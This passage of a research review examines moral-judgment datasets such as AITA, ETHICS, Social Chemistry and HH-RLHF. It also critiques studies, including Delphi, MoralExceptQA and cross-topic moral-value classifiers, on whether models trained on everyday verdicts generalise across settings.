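*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts on the AITA forum from April 2018 to July 2021, with more than 11 million comments. A program grouped posts with similar meanings and labelled each group by its most prominent words. The largest groups were family (21% of posts), the office (8.4%) and weddings (4.2%). Together they make up only a third of the posts, so the full share about home life or work could be higher.

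Family posts outnumber office posts by 2.5 to one. With the invented theft figures from earlier, that ratio would be just enough for a reward model that ignores the setting to give silence the higher score, at work as well as at home.

Yudkin and colleagues also sorted the posts by type of moral dilemma. They read a few hundred posts and drew up a list of 29 types, which 1,227 participants then used to label 5,090 posts. A language model trained on those labels classified the rest. A post could contain several types.

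- *Relational transgression*, doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of, appeared in 44.2% of posts.
- *Behavioural overreaction* appeared in 35.7%.
- *Relational omission*, which means failing to do what the other person wants or expects, appeared in 24.0%.
- *Unintended harm* appeared in 22.9%.

These figures describe the kind of problem, not the setting where it occurs. An employee who annoys a colleague by leaving early every Friday could count as a relational transgression just as much as a husband who goes fishing on his anniversary.

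To measure condemnation, the researchers took the posts whose author had done the act being judged and calculated the share of votes that blamed the author, alone or with others. The average was 31%. Dishonesty drew the most blame, with 45.3% for cheating in a cooperative or trusting situation and 43.2% for deliberate deception. Passing judgment on other people drew 42.7%, also more than the 39.2% for intentional harm. Relational omissions drew the least blame, at 23.6%.

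A model trained on these votes might wrongly learn that lying is worse than hurting someone. People post on AITA when they are unsure whether they did wrong, and someone who has beaten up a neighbour probably doesn't need to ask. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that the worst harms are likely to be missing, so the comparison is between fairly mild harms and fairly mild lies. Even people who cheated escaped blame in more than half of the votes.

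### Close and distant people

About 80% of the posts name a recognisable relationship, such as a mother, boyfriend or manager, and the type of dilemma varies with the relationship. Cheating dilemmas more often involve boyfriends than mothers. People writing about their mothers more often describe failing to do what was expected of them, while those writing about their boyfriends more often describe expecting something of the boyfriend.

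Yudkin and colleagues had a separate group of people rate how close each relationship usually is, then measured how closeness is related to each type of dilemma. The standardised coefficients below are positive for types that are more common in close relationships and negative for types that are more common in distant ones.

| Type of dilemma | Association with closeness |
|---|---|
| Relational omission | 0.23 |
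| Relational transgression | 0.21 |
| Relational demand | 0.20 |
| Relational prohibition | 0.13 |
| Rudeness | −0.05 |
| Breaking a norm in public | −0.15 |
| Procedural fairness | −0.15 |
| Reporting someone to an authority | −0.18 |

The associations are modest, but they complicate any comparison of settings. Family stories contain relatively few cases about following procedure or reporting someone, so a model trained on them lacks practice with those problems as well as with offices. If the model then does badly on office cases, the cause could be the unfamiliar setting or the unfamiliar kind of problem. To separate the two, a researcher has to write the same problem into both settings, as in the invented theft example with the colleague and the brother.

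Medicine comes up much less often than work in AITA posts. Yudkin and colleagues compared posts about doctors with posts about therapists, and the degrees of freedom in their statistical test imply a total of 708 posts. The same calculation gives 56,914 posts about mothers or boyfriends. The 708 may not include every medical story, since some may be about a nurse or a sick sister. Still, a model that learned from AITA would see very few disputes between patients and the people who treat them.

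### Who posts, and who judges

According to figures that Yudkin and colleagues cite, 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29. To see whether the forum's dilemmas are unique to it, the researchers asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. Other participants then judged the stories.

Dilemma types that were common on AITA were mostly common in the new sample too, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 29 types. Relational demands, omissions and transgressions were three of the four most frequent types in both. The most common type was unintended harm in the new sample and relational transgression on AITA. Violations of privacy came up in more than 10% of the new stories, compared with 2.3% of AITA posts. People labelled the new stories, while a model labelled most of the AITA posts, which might explain some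 of this gap. Types that AITA users blamed more also tended to get higher wrongness ratings in the new sample, with a correlation of 0.68.

This is good evidence that the dilemmas on AITA aren't wildly unusual. But the correlations are about types of dilemma, so they don't show whether 21% family and 8.4% office is a normal mix of settings. The new sample was also entirely American. Yudkin and colleagues expect dilemmas in more collectivist societies to involve relational obligations even more often, but they haven't tested this.

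Agreement on individual cases was weaker than agreement on types. In the labelling study, participants' own verdicts on the 5,090 posts correlated with the Reddit verdicts at 0.59. A model trained on AITA therefore learns judgments that outsiders often but far from always share.

The crowd workers behind Social Chemistry are a narrower group. Forbes and colleagues report that of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white, 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more, and 63% had no children. Many of the rules about how parents should behave must therefore come from people who aren't parents. Forbes and colleagues say that their study covers the norms of English-speaking North America.

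### What a filter for agreement removes

Researchers who want clear labels usually discard the cases on which people disagree. For the long accounts in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues kept only AITA posts with at least 100 votes (counting upvotes on comments) and at least 95% agreement. They removed highly political and highly sexual posts, then balanced the numbers of "wrong" and "not wrong" verdicts. They put about 1,000 posts with a nearly even split into a separate, unlabelled set. For most of the short examples, five new workers judged each case, and the researchers kept the case only if at least four agreed. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset modelled on ETHICS, also leaves out split judgments, and Emelin and colleagues skipped controversial rules when they chose prompts for Moral Stories.

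Some of this filtering directly removes parts of life. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, one of the hardest moral questions in medicine, and capital punishment, a standard political dispute. A dataset without these topics may still include hospitals and elections, but it lacks some of the questions that make those settings morally distinctive.

A filter can also change the mix of settings without anyone intending it. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible judges would give the majority answer to a case. If five judges answer independently, the chance that at least four of them give that answer is

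$$P(\text{kept}) = p^5 + 5p^4(1-p)$$

In the invented theft example, 90% of people favour reporting a colleague and 70% favour keeping quiet about a brother. The formula gives the workplace case a 0.92 chance of being kept and the family case a 0.53 chance, so a collection that starts with equal numbers of each would end up with 37% family cases. The 95% rule for AITA posts is much stricter, and with 100 independent votes, both kinds of case would usually fail it.

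In this example, family cases are the more divisive ones, but in a real dataset it could be the other way round. A filter for agreement removes a larger share of cases from whichever setting people disagree about more. The remaining cases there will be the easy ones, and a model may then do well on tests from that setting because the tests are easy.

Filtering may also make moral agreement between countries look higher than it is. When workers in India judged the short commonsense cases in ETHICS, their majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. But all the cases these workers judged had already passed a test for agreement, so the figure doesn't measure how often Indian and American workers would agree on the cases that failed it.

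Scruples and DailyDilemmas avoid the problem in different ways. For Scruples, Lourie and colleagues kept posts with split votes and trained models to predict the split. For DailyDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues chose actions that Social Chemistry's workers had marked as controversial or as merely common opinion, and left out those on which nearly everyone agrees.

### What is in the preference data

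Most preference pairs don't include a story about how a third person behaved, so any moral lesson comes from which of the two replies the rater chose.

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, examined which values training data contain. They searched nine journals, mainly in philosophy, for papers on human values and grouped the values they found into seven categories. Five annotators from India, the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan then labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. On a trial set of 200 examples, the annotators agreed closely (0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement).

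| Value | Share of the 6,501 labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Information seeking (for immediate use) | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge (for deeper understanding) | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. One, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, contains rated answers to questions. The other, Alpaca GPT-4, contains instructions with answers written by GPT-4, so the part Obi and colleagues used has no preference pairs. In a check of 500 classifications, 84% were correct.

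| Dataset | Who judged or wrote the answers | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen replies | Human raters | 33.8% | 31.7% | 1.76% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected replies | Human raters | 33.7% | 31.8% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | Human raters | 78.2% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 66.6% | 26.5% | 0.17% |

In WebGPT Comparisons, 0.04% is about eight of the 19,578 examples. The classifier is wrong in roughly one case in six, so a figure that small could easily be off by a factor of several. The finding that knowledge and information dominate is much more reliable, because together they account for well over half of the examples in every dataset.

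Knowledge and information are not settings, though. Obi and colleagues place a question about where to get a flu vaccine under information seeking and one about how to lose ten pounds quickly under well-being, although both are about health. They place a conversation with a user who wants to rob a dentist after work under duty and accountability, because the assistant advises against it. Sorting the same conversations by part of life would produce a different table, which can't be derived from the seven categories.

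The table is also hard to read as a list of the values that training rewards, because the shares for chosen and rejected replies are almost identical. If the labels captured what the raters preferred, the shares would probably differ. More likely, the labels mostly capture what the user asked. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation differ only in the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each version, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the replies that the raters compared.

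The annotators read some of the preferred replies closely, and not all of those set a good example. In one, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply suggests changing the definition of a woman. A count of topics wouldn't reveal this, because HH-RLHF could contain plenty of conversations about the treatment of women and a model could still learn the wrong lesson from some of them.

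### Does a rare topic teach less?

Obi and colleagues argue that so few of the examples concern justice and rights that the data is virtually unable to capture the full range of people's preferences on these subjects. They worry most about models for medicine and law enforcement, where ethical reasoning matters most. The worry is reasonable, but they measured only what the datasets contain. They didn't train chatbots on different mixtures to test whether more examples about justice led to better behavior.

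A small share of the training examples may have more than a small effect. In the ship-dispatch experiments of Baines and colleagues, replacing 2% of the training examples made one model mostly lose the motive it had learned, and justice and rights make up nearly the same share of HH-RLHF. But those replacements set two motives directly against each other, and an isolated question about animal rights among thousands of recipe requests is unlikely to be as informative.

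A model has already read about hospitals, courts and elections in its first round of training, so a setting that is missing from the value examples isn't new to it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ETHICS as large enough to test what a trained model understands about ethics but too small to instil that understanding. If they are right, fine-tuning on such data mainly draws out and adjusts what a model has already learned, and the gaps in AITA may matter less than their size suggests. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the number of examples and the kinds of problem fixed while changing the share that comes from each setting. Training on all of ETHICS or all of Scruples can't separate the effect of family stories from that of office stories.

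## Does a model trained on everyday verdicts judge other cases well?

If value examples mainly draw out what a model already knows, a model trained on everyday verdicts might judge a hospital case well without having seen one in training. Since 2021, researchers have tested such models on new kinds of questions, in text games, and on unusual exceptions to familiar rules. Every test changed something besides the setting, and what we can conclude from each depends on what else changed.

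### Delphi (2021)

The first experiments used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do, but the same problems of interpretation remain.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model, Delphi, on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. Their sources included Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories and the short commonsense cases from ETHICS. On examples held back from these collections, which were new to Delphi but similar to the cases it was trained on, it gave the right judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

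The researchers fine-tuned Delphi on 100 examples from each of the five ETHICS tasks to see whether its knowledge would carry over to other moral frameworks. They did the same with two baselines, T5-11B (a general language model with 11 billion parameters) and Unicorn (T5-11B trained further on commonsense questions). Delphi is Unicorn trained further on the moral judgments, so the difference between Delphi's and Unicorn's scores comes from those judgments.

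| ETHICS task | T5-11B | Unicorn | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 33.9 / 21.1 | 47.6 / 36.3 | 55.6 / 43.3 |
| Deontology | 16.9 / 11.0 | 24.7 / 17.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 |
| Virtue ethics | 1.6 / 0.8 | 20.1 / 14.2 | 29.5 / 18.2 |
| Utilitarianism | 82.8 / 70.4 | 80.3 / 70.2 | 84.9 / 76.0 |
| Commonsense morality | 69.9 / 55.4 | 72.8 / 57.9 | 81.0 / 69.0 |

The figures are percentages correct on the regular and the hard test. The first three tasks look much harder than they are because their examples come in groups of four or five near-identical versions, and a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. If errors were independent, Delphi's 49.6% on deontology would correspond to about 84% of single examples correct, and Unicorn's 24.7% to about 70%. The gap is still large, but smaller than the doubled score suggests.

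The table shows that everyday judgments gave Delphi an advantage. All three models saw the same 100 examples per task, and Delphi did better than the other two. But Jiang and colleagues don't report how Delphi did before it saw those examples, so we can't tell how well it would have done without them. The examples taught the models the format of each task, and perhaps some of its content. The commonsense task wasn't entirely new to Delphi, since its short cases were already in the training data. The tasks also differ by moral theory and type of question, and they aren't controlled for which parts of life they cover.

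In one of their tests, they didn't fine-tune the models on any examples from the target dataset. They fine-tuned the three models to detect hate speech on 100 examples from one dataset and tested them on another, made up of tweets from hate groups and their followers. Delphi reached 69.4% accuracy, Unicorn 68.5% and T5-11B 68.0%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Delphi led Unicorn more clearly on later, harder rounds of the first dataset, scoring 67.6 to 62.3. However, Delphi's moral training had already included examples about racism, sexism and other prejudice.

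### What Delphi did with context

Delphi often changed its verdict sensibly when the circumstances changed. It disapproved of mowing the lawn at night but accepted it "if you live in the middle of nowhere." On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this, it was right 88.7% of the time, compared with at most 75.4% for GPT-3.

Irrelevant phrases could also change Delphi's verdicts. It judged torturing a cat "in secret" to be cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" to be okay. It accepted genocide "if it creates jobs." Jiang and colleagues suspect that innocuous wording that usually accompanies good actions can flip the verdict on a bad one. In a test with fewer odd cases, responding to such surface cues could easily pass for sensitivity to context.

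In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model either on bare acts such as "ignoring", which made up about 7% of the data, or on a random 1% of all the data, which included acts with circumstances attached. The model trained on the random sample did better with far fewer examples. The test probably favoured it, because most situations in the collection come with circumstances. Still, the result is a reason for caution about removing the setting from value examples, which the instructions for writing Social Chemistry's rules encouraged.

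### A judge in a text adventure

In another early experiment, a model trained on ETHICS was used to steer a game-playing program away from immoral actions. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands to explore a world and solve puzzles. Annotators spent six months reading the games' source code, marking every morally relevant action and rating its severity from 1 to 3. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

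The player was an existing program that estimates the value $Q$ of each possible action $a$ in a situation $c$ and favours high values. The judge was a language model called RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the commonsense part of ETHICS, which gave each action an immorality score $f(a)$. If the score exceeded a threshold $\tau$, the program deducted 10 from the action's value:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

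The deduction was large enough to rule the action out in practice. With the judge in place, the average severity of immoral actions per episode fell from 3.13 to 1.90, a drop of 39%. (The paper's text gives the drop as 64%, which doesn't match its table.) Progress through the games fell only from 3.68% to 3.64% of the available score. A perfect judge, which used the annotations themselves, would have reduced the severity to 0.13.

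Since the judge learned from stories about ordinary life and not from the games, this result is closer to real transfer than Delphi's results on ETHICS. But the benefit was uneven. Severity fell in 22 games and rose in three, and two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction. Without them, severity would have fallen by about a quarter.

The judge also received only a sentence such as "I take the medicine", without the room, the other characters or anything that had happened before. Taking medicine from a cabinet can be theft in one scene and a rescue in another, but the judge had to give both the same score. Only verdicts on isolated acts therefore carried over from ETHICS. Those are enough to discourage murder and theft, which are wrong in nearly every setting, but the experiment couldn't show whether the judge would apply a different standard where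 the setting called for one.

### When a familiar rule has an exception

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tests models on cases where a good judge has to depart from the usual verdict. Its test set, MoralExceptQA, has 148 cases about three rules. Two are the familiar rules against jumping the queue and interfering with other people's property. The third is an invented summer camp rule against "cannonballing" into the pool, because the splashes would ruin the art in a poolside tent or the noise would distract the children making it. The correct answer for each case is the one most participants gave. Only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours skip the line, but 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first.

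Delphi did poorly. It judged 61.3% of cases correctly, and a program that always forbids the exception would get 60.8%. Its scores on the queue and property cases are identical to that program's, so it apparently forbade every exception there. An improved version, trained on another 200,000 judgments, reached only 62.2%.

Jin and colleagues got somewhat better results without any additional training. They had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, first answer questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. Its accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, but it became much less rigid. Its weighted F1, which gives little credit for always answering "no", rose from 53.9 to 64.5, compared with 48.5 for Delphi. Delphi had presumably learned many rules that hold in the usual case. To recognize exceptions, it would have needed to represent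 each rule's purpose, which short verdicts on everyday acts seldom mention.

The queue cases nearly test the effect of setting, since they apply one rule in a deli, an airport, a classroom and a bathroom line. But the reasons for cutting in line also change with the place, and the published scores combine all four. Jin and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT gave similar answers to similarly worded cases. The correlation was only 0.19 across the whole set but 0.90 among the bathroom cases, where the model may have been responding mostly to the wording. But it was −0.87 for cases that mention a hundred dollars, so figures for such small groups may not mean much.

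### Do models need a similar case in the training data?

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument for expecting poor transfer. Language models learn what words mean largely from the words around them, so they tend to represent similar-sounding texts similarly. But situations with nothing in common on the surface can raise the same moral concern. Two of the paper's examples, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed", both carry Social Chemistry's label for undermining authority. Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained on such labels has to memorise a scattered collection of situations, and that it will get a new one right only if the training data included something similar.

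They first tested this with BERT, a small language model from 2018. They fine-tuned it on 7,500 examples to name the moral foundation behind a situation or behind a short rule about it. For comparison, they also trained it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On the moral tasks, BERT did much better on its training examples than on new ones, and with the short rules its training accuracy approached 100%. The gap was much smaller for film reviews. The researchers then reduced the moral labels to two and added more training data. Accuracy on film reviews kept rising, but accuracy on new Social Chemistry examples did not improve, and accuracy on a second moral dataset improved only slightly.

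The gap has other possible explanations. Most readers can tell whether a reviewer liked a film, but it is much less obvious that expelling a child from his own party is about authority and not care. A model can memorise debatable labels without finding a pattern that predicts new ones. Naming the foundation is also a different task from judging the act, so a model that labels the birthday party example "care" could still condemn the person who threw the child out.

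Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to produce moral verdicts and rules, and looked for the training cases that supported each new answer.

1. Draw a random sample of training cases.
2. Give each one a score, which is the similarity between the model's internal states for the two situations multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the training case's own verdict.
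3. Measure how probable the model finds that same verdict for the new situation.
4. Sort the training cases by score, and check whether the verdicts of the higher-scoring half are on average more probable for the new situation than those of the lower-scoring half.

The higher-scoring half came out ahead in 97% to nearly 100% of new situations for verdicts, depending on the model and dataset, and in 91% to 93% for rules. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by similarity to what they have seen.

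That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. The method checks whether a model's answer resembles those of nearby training cases, not whether the answer is correct. The researchers also didn't remove the similar cases and retrain the model, which would have shown whether the answer depended on them. The same pattern could have a simpler cause, which is that a verdict such as "it's wrong" is very common in the data. The model will then give that verdict a high probability for almost any situation, and training cases with that verdict will get high scores in step 2 and high probabilities in step 3, even if they have nothing to do with the new case.

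The researchers also counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training cases for each new situation shared its moral foundation. If the models had grasped the underlying concern, most of the ten should share that foundation. Fine-tuning that also taught the foundations improved the answers but generally left this share about the same. However, models handle film reviews well, and there only about half of the top ten had the same label as the new review, roughly what chance would give with two labels. A low share is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to understand.

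How well these results generalize also depends on the models. BERT is tiny by current standards, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are small. Liu and colleagues didn't test a larger model, which may well represent the two Social Chemistry examples as alike in some morally relevant way. Both examples come from family life, but the paper's claim is about situations that differ in wording and content, and these can differ as much within one home as between a home and an office.

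In a follow-up paper, *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy. They trained small models on explanations that went step by step from an action to its consequences, then to the moral foundations involved and finally to a verdict. A larger DeepSeek model wrote these explanations. With 23,500 training examples, a model with 3 billion parameters judged 76.6% of new cases correctly, compared with 66.5% when trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When trained on verdicts alone, it scored 24.9%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so something else must have been wrong with that baseline.

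The ten-point gain over ordinary reasoning is more informative because it suggests that explanations can help a model learn more than a list of verdicts. But the new cases came from the same dataset as the training cases, and the researchers kept only the 26% of examples on which all annotators agreed. The study is therefore evidence of better learning within one collection of clear cases, and it does not show whether the same steps would help in a courtroom or on a hospital ward.

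### Teaching a theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used named ethical theories instead of everyday verdicts. They took two-option dilemmas from an existing dataset and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist. A utilitarian looks for the best outcome, a deontologist for the duties that apply, and a virtue ethicist for what a good person would do. They kept 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing.

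A separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained for each theory. During reinforcement learning, each copy earned 3 points for choosing the option its theory favoured and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could earn up to 2 more for using words typical of the theory. The test prompts didn't mention any theory, so the model had to apply what it had learned without being told to.

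The model's utilitarian score on the test dilemmas rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and its deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no gain, perhaps because the model already leaned that way, with a score of 0.586 before training.

It is easy to misread these numbers as accuracies. An and Du first calculate a raw score $s_f$ between 0 and 1 for each theory $f$, based on how often the model chooses the options that fit it. They then convert the three raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

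$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s_{f'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much the formula exaggerates differences. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the raw scores are 0.8 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for each of the others. The utilitarian share is then 0.965, almost exactly the published figure, although the model would have chosen the utilitarian option only about 80% of the time. The actual value of $\tau$ may differ, but it must be below about 0.24, because with a larger value, raw scores between 0 and 1 couldn't produce shares as far apart as the published ones. The gain of 0.757 therefore doesn't mean the model improved by 76 percentage points.

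The published scores are also each model's best on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then declined. Selecting scores this way somewhat inflates the results, but it is very unlikely to account for the whole utilitarian gain.

So the models did learn something that carried over to new dilemmas, which counts against the idea that a small model can only copy the verdict from a similar training example. But An and Du call the test dilemmas out-of-distribution only because they were not in the training set. They made both sets by splitting one pool of dilemmas by position in the list. The pool includes a wounded enemy soldier, a police officer facing an armed abuser, and a terminally ill mother who asks for help to die. War, policing and illness could all appear in both sets, so the new dilemmas don't necessarily have new settings.

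A theory such as utilitarianism also differs from everyday verdicts because it is meant to apply everywhere, so learning it gives a model little basis for treating an office differently from a family. But most people's judgments depend on the relationship, as Earp and colleagues found. Even if a model can apply one theory to many dilemmas, that doesn't show it could also learn where a local norm stops applying.

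### From a friend's groceries to customer service

The closest thing to a test across settings is an experiment on bending rules in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025). It used ten scenarios, each with a policy and six degrees of violation. In one, a friend baking a birthday cake asks for flour but says not to pay more than $10, and the price varies from $10.01 to $25. In others, a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, or a family earns slightly too much to qualify for welfare benefits. Asked what they would do, 303 Americans were mostly flexible about small violations. For example, 92.3% would buy the flour at one cent over the limit. The models almost always refused, even OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers.

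The researchers then fine-tuned models on people's decisions and explanations from a single scenario and tested them on the other nine. They measured the average gap between how often the models refused and how often people did.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Scenario it trained on | The nine other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (50 explanations) | 42.6 points | 15.9 points | 23.6 points |
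| Gemini 2.5 Flash (303 explanations) | 37.4 points | 21.9 points | 15.8 points |

GPT-4o kept about 70% of its improvement on scenarios it hadn't trained on. Gemini came closer to people's judgments on the new scenarios than on the old ones, which would be odd if it had learned the details of a particular situation. The models seem to have learned something like "small violations matter less", which applies to both groceries and delivery distances. DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the models were instead refusing less often regardless of the size of the violation, and concluded that they weren't.

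Explanations helped GPT-4o. When it was trained on 303 yes-or-no answers from a scenario instead of 50 explanations, it was still 29.3 points away from people even on that scenario. Gemini did slightly better with answers alone than with explanations. Training on reasons may therefore help some models more than others.

These scenarios come from different parts of life, including friendship, shopping and public benefits, but the rule, the stakes and the kind of excuse change along with the setting. A model trained on the flour might do well with the torn shirt because it can apply a lesson about friends to customers, or because both cases involve a small amount of money and an obviously reasonable request. The averages over nine targets also don't show whether some pairs of scenarios transfer better than others. Nearly all the models started out too strict, so more leniency was usually an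 improvement. A harder test would include a target where people are stricter than in the source.

More recent work has left this gap open. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on medical ethics over several rounds and tested only on medical scenarios. Its answers improved, although some got slightly worse again in later rounds. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, each presented in several ways. Superficial edits had little effect, but models often changed whom they blamed when the story was told from another point of view or the prompt asked for the verdict and explanation in a different order. A test that moves a dilemma from a kitchen to a clinic would therefore have to keep the point of view and the prompt fixed,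 since changing either could change the verdict.

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to train a model on everyday verdicts and then test it on the same conflicts moved to a clinic, a court or an office. None of the studies above isolates the effect of the setting. A researcher could easily turn the flour scenario into such a test by keeping the limit at $10 and the price at $10.01, and varying whether the instruction comes from a friend, an employer or a hospital's purchasing department.

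## Does learning to recognise values in one public debate carry over to another?

Researchers have also tested transfer between public debates, using a simpler task. The model reads a short text, such as a tweet, and names the moral foundations the writer appeals to, without having to decide whether the writer is right. For example, a tweet that tells parents to teach their children to obey the law appeals to authority.

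Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) ran the most systematic of these tests in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*. They used 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, hate speech, the 2016 US presidential election, MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. Each tweet has one or more of eleven labels: "nonmoral", and a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations (care and harm, for example). At least three annotators labelled each tweet, and a majority vote decided its final labels.

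The platform, the language and the labels stay the same across the seven topics, so this comparison isolates the effect of topic much better than most. But the topics are all public issues in the United States, so they are more alike than a family and a hospital are. They also differ in how often people express each value. The hate-speech tweets include 4,509 labelled "nonmoral" and only four labelled "fairness".

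For each topic in turn, the researchers trained BERT, the small 2018 model, in four ways:

- on the other six topics only
- on the new topic only
- on the other six first, then on the new one
- on all seven together.

### From six topics to a seventh

The study measures success with F1, which combines two things: how many of the tweets that the classifier gives a label really have it, and how many of the tweets with that label it finds. Micro F1 pools the decisions on all eleven labels, so common labels count most. Macro F1 calculates a score for each label separately and averages them, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. (The paper describes micro F1 as a weighted average of the separate scores, but its figures for always answering "nonmoral" only fit the pooled version.)

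| New topic | Trained on the other six | Trained on the new topic | Always "nonmoral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 63.7 | 68.0 | 37.9 |
| Baltimore protests | 63.2 | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| Black Lives Matter | 76.1 | 84.4 | 28.3 |
| Hate speech | 83.9 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| 2016 election | 63.4 | 70.9 | 44.5 |
| MeToo | 54.3 | 59.4 | 27.9 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 49.2 | 65.3 | 26.4 |
| Average | 64.8 | 73.1 | 46.0 |

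These are micro F1 scores on the new topic. To see how much carried over, we can compare the gain from training on other topics with the gain from training on the topic itself:

$$\frac{64.8 - 46.0}{73.1 - 46.0} = 0.69$$

Training on six other topics therefore gives about 69% of the possible improvement. This ratio is calculated from the paper's averages and doesn't appear in the paper itself. The Baltimore protests and the hate-speech collection lower the ratio. Most tweets in both express no value, so always answering "nonmoral" already does well on them, and the six-topic classifier did worse than that. Without these two topics, the ratio is 77%.

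The six-topic classifier achieved 96% of the gain in macro F1 that training on the topic itself gave over always answering "nonmoral". It averaged 45.1, compared with 46.7 for the classifier trained on the topic and 5.6 for always answering "nonmoral". The other topics probably helped by supplying examples of values that are rare in the new one. Only 40 of the All Lives Matter tweets are labelled "betrayal", compared with 1,471 across the other six topics. Misjudging whether a tweet expressed any value at all accounted for 67% of the six-topic classifier's errors, compared with 59% for the classifier trained on the topic.

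Its errors were also harder to defend. No annotator had chosen its answer in 40% of them, about twice the share for the classifier trained on the topic.

### How much do variety and quantity matter?

Transfer was much weaker in the opposite direction, from one topic to the other six. A classifier trained on one topic averaged 53.3 on the other six, compared with 73.4 for one trained on those six and 45.9 for always answering "nonmoral". Training on one topic therefore gave only 27% of the improvement over always answering "nonmoral" that training on the six gave.

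The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because the amount of data differs. The transferred classifier had about six times as many tweets as the classifier it was compared with in the first case, and about a sixth as many in the second. The paper's appendix allows a fairer comparison, because there Liscio and colleagues trained on one topic and tested on one other. If we leave out Baltimore and hate speech again, the 20 remaining pairs average 52.2, which is 52% of the possible gain. Training on a single other topic of similar size thus provides about half the gain of training on the target topic, and training on six provides about three quarters. The improvement from one topic to six could come from more variety, more data or both, since nobody trained a classifier on a sixth of the tweets from each of the six topics.

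The choice of topic matters as well. Training on Black Lives Matter alone gave a micro F1 of 64.1 on All Lives Matter and 65.2 on the election, slightly better than training on all six topics. Adding the other five helped only with the rarer values, raising macro F1 by four or five points.

Hurricane Sandy had by far the largest drop, from 65.3 to 49.2. It is the only natural disaster among the seven topics, so lessons from political arguments may not carry over well to an emergency. But Sandy also has the smallest share of nonmoral tweets and is the only topic where care is the most common value. A classifier that had learned how often people express each value in political arguments would do badly on Sandy even if it could recognise care well. A researcher could separate these explanations by selecting tweets so that every topic had the same mix of labels.

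### Learning a new topic and forgetting old ones

After training on the other six topics, a classifier needed only 10% of the new topic's tweets, roughly 500, to do about as well as one trained from scratch on 90% of them. The general skill of recognising values had apparently carried over and needed only a small adjustment for the new topic.

That correction made the model worse at the old topics, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. After training on the full data for the new topic, average micro F1 on the original six fell from 73.4 to 66.2, and macro F1 fell from 66.1 to 54.9. Even with 10% of the new data, they fell by about 4 and 7 points. The losses were greatest when the new topic was hate speech, where there is little to learn except to answer "nonmoral". In that case, micro F1 on the other topics fell from 71.1 to 56.6. It fell by only two points when the new topic was Black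 Lives Matter.

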